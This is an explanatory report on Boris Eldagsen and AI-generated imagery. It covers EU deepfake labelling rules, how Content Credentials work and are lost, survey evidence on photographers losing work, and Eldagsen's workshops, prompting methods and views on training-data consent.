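Suppose a professional artist in Berlin makes a picture like "The Electrician" today, in the style of a 1940s photograph and showing two women who never existed. The new picture may well be a deepfake, because the women could plausibly have existed. Eldagsen's original needs no label because he made it before August 2026, although the Commission encourages labelling older work too. The analysis below applies the guidelines and the code to this invented case, and a court might decide differently.

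In a gallery, the artist can probably use the lighter labelling rules for art. A notice at the entrance or a line in the leaflet would be enough, provided it includes the "AI" mark and visitors see it before the picture. If the show is openly presented as AI art, the picture may not count as a deepfake, because nobody expects a photograph. A gallery that only hangs the work is not a deployer.

In a photo contest, the first viewers are the jurors, and they expect photographs. A creative category may make it evident that the entry is art, and then a clear note with it could be enough. If it doesn't, the picture itself needs a label. Either way, the artist has to disclose the AI before the jury looks. An artist who sent only a picture and a title, as Eldagsen did, would probably break the law today. The organisers would not have to repeat the disclosure when they published the winners, so the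 public could still see the picture without it.

If a magazine prints the portrait beside a news story about women in wartime, the picture helps to inform readers, so the easier terms no longer apply and it needs an ordinary label. If the magazine's staff generated the picture, the magazine must provide that label. If the artist supplied it with a label in the corner and the magazine cropped the label out, the magazine would not breach Article 50, though it might breach a contract. Many newsrooms would reject the picture anyway. Schwelle and Urban tell photographers that editorial clients generally forbid manipulation, with or without AI.

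### How Content Credentials work and get lost

None of this helps a photographer show that a picture is real. Content Credentials are a tool for that, and they can also identify AI images. The IPTC's *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026), from the news industry's technical standards body, describes how they work. A camera or editing program records how it made or changed a file. It also stores a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and signs the record with a secret digital key. Other software can check the signature and calculate the hash again. If someone has altered the picture since it was signed, the hashes won't match. A publisher can add its own signature to show that it vouches for the picture.

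Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony have released cameras that support the system, and France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcast. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft attach credentials to their AI-generated content.

The weak point of credentials is that they are stored as metadata, which many programs remove. A publisher's content management system or the network that delivers its web pages may strip them unless someone configures both to keep them. LinkedIn displays a small "cr" symbol on pictures with credentials but removes the data from the copy that users see. A forger can also delete the credentials. An invisible watermark, or a fingerprint stored in a registry, can help software find the lost credentials, but both methods sometimes miss a match or report a false one.

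Publishers also have a good reason to remove credentials, because the original record may reveal where a photographer was working or put a source in danger. Until better redaction tools are widespread, the IPTC advises publishers to strip the earlier record and sign a new one containing only what they are willing to vouch for. This protects people, but it breaks the chain of custody that Eldagsen wants to make central. Readers can verify who published the picture but must take the publisher's word for the earlier steps. Most readers won't see the credentials at all, because browsers do not show them by default.

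### What labels do to belief

The European Commission tested several designs of its "AI" icon on people in a number of EU countries. It reports that all the designs were easy to notice, but those with an added word such as "modified" did significantly better for noticeability and clarity. The code gives no sample size or scores, but states that the full study will follow.

The IPTC also points to a study of C2PA labels with 6,000 participants in the United States, Britain and Norway. According to its title, the labels increase trust in digital news platforms. That is encouraging for publishers, but people can trust a platform more without getting better at judging its pictures.

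Neither result establishes how labels affect the way people judge unlabelled pictures. People who get used to seeing "AI" on generated images may start to assume that unlabelled images are photographs, and Article 50 allows many fakes to go unlabelled.

Certifying real pictures could cause the opposite mistake, leading people to dismiss real pictures that lack credentials. The IPTC hopes that missing credentials will one day be enough to warn people that content may be untrustworthy, but genuine files often lose them. A witness might film police violence on an old phone and send the video through an app that strips its metadata. Officials embarrassed by the video could then cite the missing credentials as evidence that it is fake. Certification could therefore add to the general suspicion that Eldagsen fears, unless newsrooms also check and vouch for pictures that arrive without credentials.

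## What does Eldagsen expect to happen to photographers' work, and what does he teach them?

Eldagsen expects AI to replace most photography except documentary work. He values news photographs because they record something that happened, and he bases his forecast on whether a picture has to do that. A client who doesn't need a record of anything real can order a generated picture instead. But he has stated the forecast in stronger and weaker forms, and the difference matters to photographers planning their careers.

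Eldagsen made his strongest prediction to the curator Anika Meier, in an undated interview that shows some of his work from 2024. "Any form of photography that is not documentary will be replaced by AI," he told her, and people would take photographs only when they needed authenticity. In 2024 he told The Phoblographer, a photography website, that documentary photography would always have a place, but AI images were already replacing many other kinds. In February 2025 he told Bisson that AI could replace, and was replacing, every area of photography except authentic documentary pictures. A month later he was more cautious with Baki, writing that "many" non-documentary forms would "likely" disappear.

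Eldagsen gave no timetable in any of these interviews. He told The Phoblographer that he predicted only that he would keep being surprised, which is hard to reconcile with "any form".

Eldagsen sees a historical irony in AI taking work away from photographers. When photography took work away from painters, it let painting move away from depiction, whereas AI leaves photographers with depiction.

### Which jobs he means

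In April 2023, Salon's *It's going to destroy jobs* (2023) warned of job losses in its headline, although Eldagsen told the magazine that the arts had room for any approach and any tool. He has continued to distinguish between art and commerce. He told Meier that commercial photographers "rightly fear" becoming redundant, whereas colleagues with professorships came to his workshops out of curiosity. He said that generic jobs would disappear and that in others, professionals would move into quality control.

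Eldagsen hosts a podcast with Jürgen Scriba. According to the Deutscher Fotorat's notes, the hosts' own part of the March 2026 episode covered a new Google tool that turns simple source material into professional product pictures and could considerably change the market for product photography.

The April episode covered bread-and-butter jobs, the routine commissions that often pay for a photographer's more ambitious work. The subject came up in the part with guests, the lawyer Anke Schierholz of VG Bild-Kunst and Christoph Künne, a co-founder of the magazine DOCMA. The notes don't show who raised it, so it may not have been Eldagsen. According to the notes, clients also increasingly expect a mixture of photography and AI, and many photographers already retouch with AI but don't like to talk about it.

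### What photographers report

The closest figures for the commercial photographers Eldagsen discusses come from the Association of Photographers (AOP), a British body whose members work for advertisers, magazines and book publishers. According to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026), about 600 of the AOP's 3,000 members answered a survey, and 58 percent said they had lost work to generative AI. The number of commissioned images they licensed had fallen by 65 percent, but their income had risen by 10 percent in a year.

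The Association of Photographers' press release, *Brave New World* (2026), instead puts income "down by 142%", which would mean that photographers had negative earnings. The figure looks like a garbled report of the increase in losses. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* says the average loss that photographers reported rose from £14,400 to £34,900, an increase of 142 percent. That average is itself unreliable, because only about 29 people seem to have put a number on their losses, given PetaPixel's figures of $1.4 million in total and $48,000 per person.

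The share of photographers who had lost work is more useful. It rose from 30 percent in September 2024 to 58 percent in February 2025, according to Digital Camera World's *Generative AI could hollow out the photo industry within five years*, and was still 58 percent a year later. Members who have lost work are probably keener to answer such a survey, and the association was using the results to lobby Parliament. Still, the survey is decent evidence that many commercial photographers have lost some commissions to AI. It doesn't show that they have lost most of their work, and the rise in income suggests they haven't, at least those still in business.

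Other figures are less alarming. Zenfolio's *2026 State of the Photography Industry* (2026) surveyed 4,916 photographers, most of them in the United States. In 2025, 35 percent of them booked more jobs than the year before, 28 percent booked fewer, and 32 percent saw no change. IBISWorld, a market research firm, estimates that revenue in the American photography industry fell slightly in 2025 and will stay flat in 2026, at $16.2 billion. These figures don't suggest that AI has already replaced the industry, but a survey of working photographers leaves out those who have given up, and total revenue can stay flat while one branch suffers big losses.

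Research on American artists in general is also fairly reassuring. Gallup describes a study in the Journal of Cultural Economics that found little evidence of AI reducing artists' earnings. Semafor's *AI is changing how artists work, research says* notes that the artists most exposed to AI even worked slightly more hours in 2024 than in 2022. But the author's summary, *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, shows that the study measured exposure to language models. Product photographers compete with image generators, so the study is weak evidence for or against Eldagsen's forecast.

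The severity of Eldagsen's forecast depends on what he counts as documentary. IBISWorld names weddings and corporate events among the industry's main segments, and most of that work isn't photojournalism. But couples want pictures of their own wedding, with the guests who actually came. If Eldagsen includes any work where the client needs authenticity, weddings are safe and the forecast is much milder than it sounds. If he means only reportage, the forecast is more severe but probably wrong, because private clients will keep paying for records of their own lives.

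The forecast is more worrying for people entering the trade. PetaPixel's *Photographers Raise Concerns as AI Use Surges Among Clients* (2026) raises the question of how young photographers will get a start if AI takes the dull jobs that older photographers learned on. One anonymous photographer feared that losing this "functional" work would undermine the whole industry. Documentary work may not make up for the loss. More of Zenfolio's photographers plan to try documentary work or photojournalism in 2026, but that doesn't mean anyone will pay them for it.

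### RIVALS

In March 2025, Eldagsen curated "RIVALS – Photography vs Promptography", an exhibition in Berlin for the European Month of Photography, in which he tried to work out what photographers should hold on to. He was responding to the photography festival in Arles the summer before, which he complained to Bisson had shown AI works without explicitly saying so, as if they were equivalent to photographs. He said museums and festivals that could not explain the difference should drop "photo" from their names and call themselves picture institutions.

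In *BERLIN*, Eldagsen lists 17 photographers and 18 AI artists. He says visitors first entered a small room with two pictures, his own "The Electrician" and Miles Astray's flamingo. Behind it was a large hall with photography on one side and promptography on the other. He had turned the differences between the two media into categories, then looked for artists to represent each one.

The gallery's text lists the categories. Photography can train people to see, and a portrait is an encounter between two people. A photograph can serve as authentic testimony, as a historical document or as a way to reflect on one's own life. The last category, "light x matter", was for work about the physical process itself.

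Promptography, by contrast, could invent new bodies and show things without harming humans or animals. It could serve as a school of ideas, give access to the inner world, and start from a text. In the inner-world category, Sabine von Bassewitz showed AI images of what it feels like to lose control of one's body to multiple sclerosis. Astray told PetaPixel (*Photography vs AI*, 2025) that photography could not have expressed this in the same way. He expected "some cannibalism" between the two media but thought both would survive.

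The exhibition doesn't fit the strong forecast very well. Only two of the six photographic categories, testimony and historical document, are plainly documentary. If portraits and experiments with light have strengths that AI can't replace, some non-documentary photography should remain.

One way to reconcile the exhibition with the forecast is to ask who benefits. A portrait session matters to the photographer and the sitter, but a company that needs a friendly face for a brochure may not care whether the session took place. The exhibition is about why people should go on photographing, while the forecast is mostly about what clients will pay for. Eldagsen tends not to separate the two when he talks about "the future of photography".

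### The workshops

Eldagsen gave his first workshop on AI images in December 2022, with the German photographic society DGPh. According to his biography, he has since taught hundreds of art directors, designers, photographers, artists, picture editors and professors. His partners have included the academy of the advertising agency Jung von Matt and several regional agencies that support creative businesses. He also teaches "AI for Creatives" at LABASAD, a design school in Barcelona.

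FREELENS's *Online-Workshops* (2023) describes two three-hour Zoom evenings that members of the photographers' association could book in January 2024. The first covered text prompts, which participants practised in live "prompt battles" with DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Adobe Firefly. The second covered prompts that include images, and participants blended pictures, swapped faces, and tried inpainting and outpainting with several programs. Each evening cost members €238 including tax and took between 10 and 25 people, so it brought in €2,000 to €5,000 before tax. The programme doesn't state Eldagsen's share.

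Eldagsen now seems to make his living from teaching. In *Der Mensch muss Kreativität in ihrem Wesen verstehen*, an undated interview with GWA, an association of German communications agencies, he said that his main sources of income were training and keynote talks and that he had left his earlier work in digital marketing.

This gives him a financial reason to tell photographers, as he does, that AI will replace much of their work and that they can learn to direct it. That doesn't make the forecast wrong, and his work also gives him daily experience with the tools he describes. The AOP's figures are a less independent check on his forecast than they seem, because an association campaigning for compensation also benefits from making the outlook seem bleak. Zenfolio has the opposite interest because it depends on photographers staying in business.

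### How he builds a prompt

Eldagsen describes working with AI as three steps: prompting, generating and evaluating. After evaluating the results, the user changes the prompt or the workflow and generates again. He told Falmouth University in 2023 that a text prompt can have up to twelve elements, including format, subject, mood, perspective, colours, lighting and genre.

An invented example shows why they matter. The prompt "two women" leaves nearly every decision to the model. The prompt "A black-and-white family portrait from the 1940s, one woman half hidden behind the other, soft window light from the left, at eye level" makes several of those decisions, including the lighting, which somebody who has never thought about light wouldn't know to specify.

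By Eldagsen's count, 75 percent of the elements draw on a photographer's knowledge, which gives older people an advantage. He said people without this knowledge still get good-looking results, but the results all look the same. He therefore kept using DALL-E 2 in class after it was outdated. It produced terrible pictures unless the student had mastered prompting, while Midjourney returned a slick picture however bad the prompt was.

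Text is only the start of his own workflow. He told Meier that he used to generate images from text, blend two to five of them into a new one, combine the result with another text prompt, and finish with inpainting and outpainting. More recently he has often started from his own older AI images, and he also makes changes while enlarging a picture. He compares himself to a conductor, and the training data to a huge, anonymous choir that he has to make sense of.

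His advice to photographers follows from this. He told Baki that photographers should bring their existing expertise to AI, try absurd prompts and welcome surprises. They should also use AI where it saves time and money. He wants them to write their own text prompts, because the more people leave prompt writing to AI, the more alike their pictures will look. He told Meier that people need to understand how AI works if they want a say in how it changes their profession.

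The part about prompting may date quickly. The notes to the March 2026 episode of his podcast praise ByteDance's video model Seedance 2.0 for turning simple prompts into cinematic clips with editing, camera movement and sound. If simple prompts are enough, knowing twelve elements is less useful than it was in 2023. Experience should stay useful for longer in evaluating pictures, since somebody still has to notice when one is dull or wrong for the client. But this is the quality control that Eldagsen predicts yesterday's professionals will do, and an agency probably needs fewer people to choose pictures than it once needed to make them.

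### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Eldagsen uses a theory by the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden to decide what people should leave to AI. She distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity tries out what the rules of an existing style allow. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas the old style ruled out.

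Eldagsen told the GWA that AI is good at combination and exploration, while transformation is still up to people. So a photographer might ask a generator for fifty variations on a portrait style, but would have to invent a new kind of portrait without it. But according to the podcast notes from March 2026, when Eldagsen brought up Boden in a discussion with the media scholar Jens Schröter, they left open whether AI can really break rules. Schröter argued that human creativity mostly builds on existing patterns too.

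Schröter's point makes the theory less reassuring. Eldagsen offers no evidence that AI can't be transformational, and even if he is right, few clients pay for transformational work. A catalogue picture of a shoe, for example, has to follow the rules of catalogue pictures. Dividing creativity this way leaves people with the rarest kind and AI with the kinds that routine commissions require. This fits Eldagsen's forecast but offers little protection to the photographers he teaches.

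### Training data and consent

In 2023 Eldagsen rejected the charge that AI copies or steals, telling Foster that a generator doesn't paste together old pictures. In March 2025 he told Baki that developers had trained many AI platforms on copyrighted material without proper consent. They neither asked the artists for permission nor paid them, which he called "a major issue". In the GWA interview he went further and said developers should use works only if the artists have opted in.

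These positions are compatible. A model may produce a new picture without copying any particular photograph, and its developer may still have needed permission to train on the photographs. But Eldagsen's emphasis has clearly shifted, since his early defence dealt only with copying, while many photographers were angry about permission.

His demand for consent is harder to reconcile with the tools he recommends. In the same written interview with Baki, he called Flux, Midjourney and Magnific "incredibly exciting", without saying whether their developers had asked anyone for permission. He could reasonably reply that he wants a rule for the whole industry, and that photographers who boycott the tools would only fall further behind. That is a fair defence of using the tools, but a weaker one of teaching hundreds of people to use them, because his workshops help create demand for products that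 he thinks may rest on unpaid work. He could at least tell students which developers had obtained consent.

Opt-in would also change the tools more than he seems to expect. In the AOP survey, 85.3 percent of photographers wanted it as the default, but 89.9 percent said they weren't interested in licensing their pictures for machine learning, according to PetaPixel. If most photographers refused, developers would have to use far fewer professional pictures or pay photographers enough to change their minds.

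On the podcast in April 2026, Schierholz thought artists could receive a share of AI companies' revenue, but the law would first have to make clear that training requires a licence. At present, artists can hardly ever prove that a developer used their work. In the same episode, Eldagsen asked whether elaborate AI images such as "The Electrician" might also be eligible for registration.
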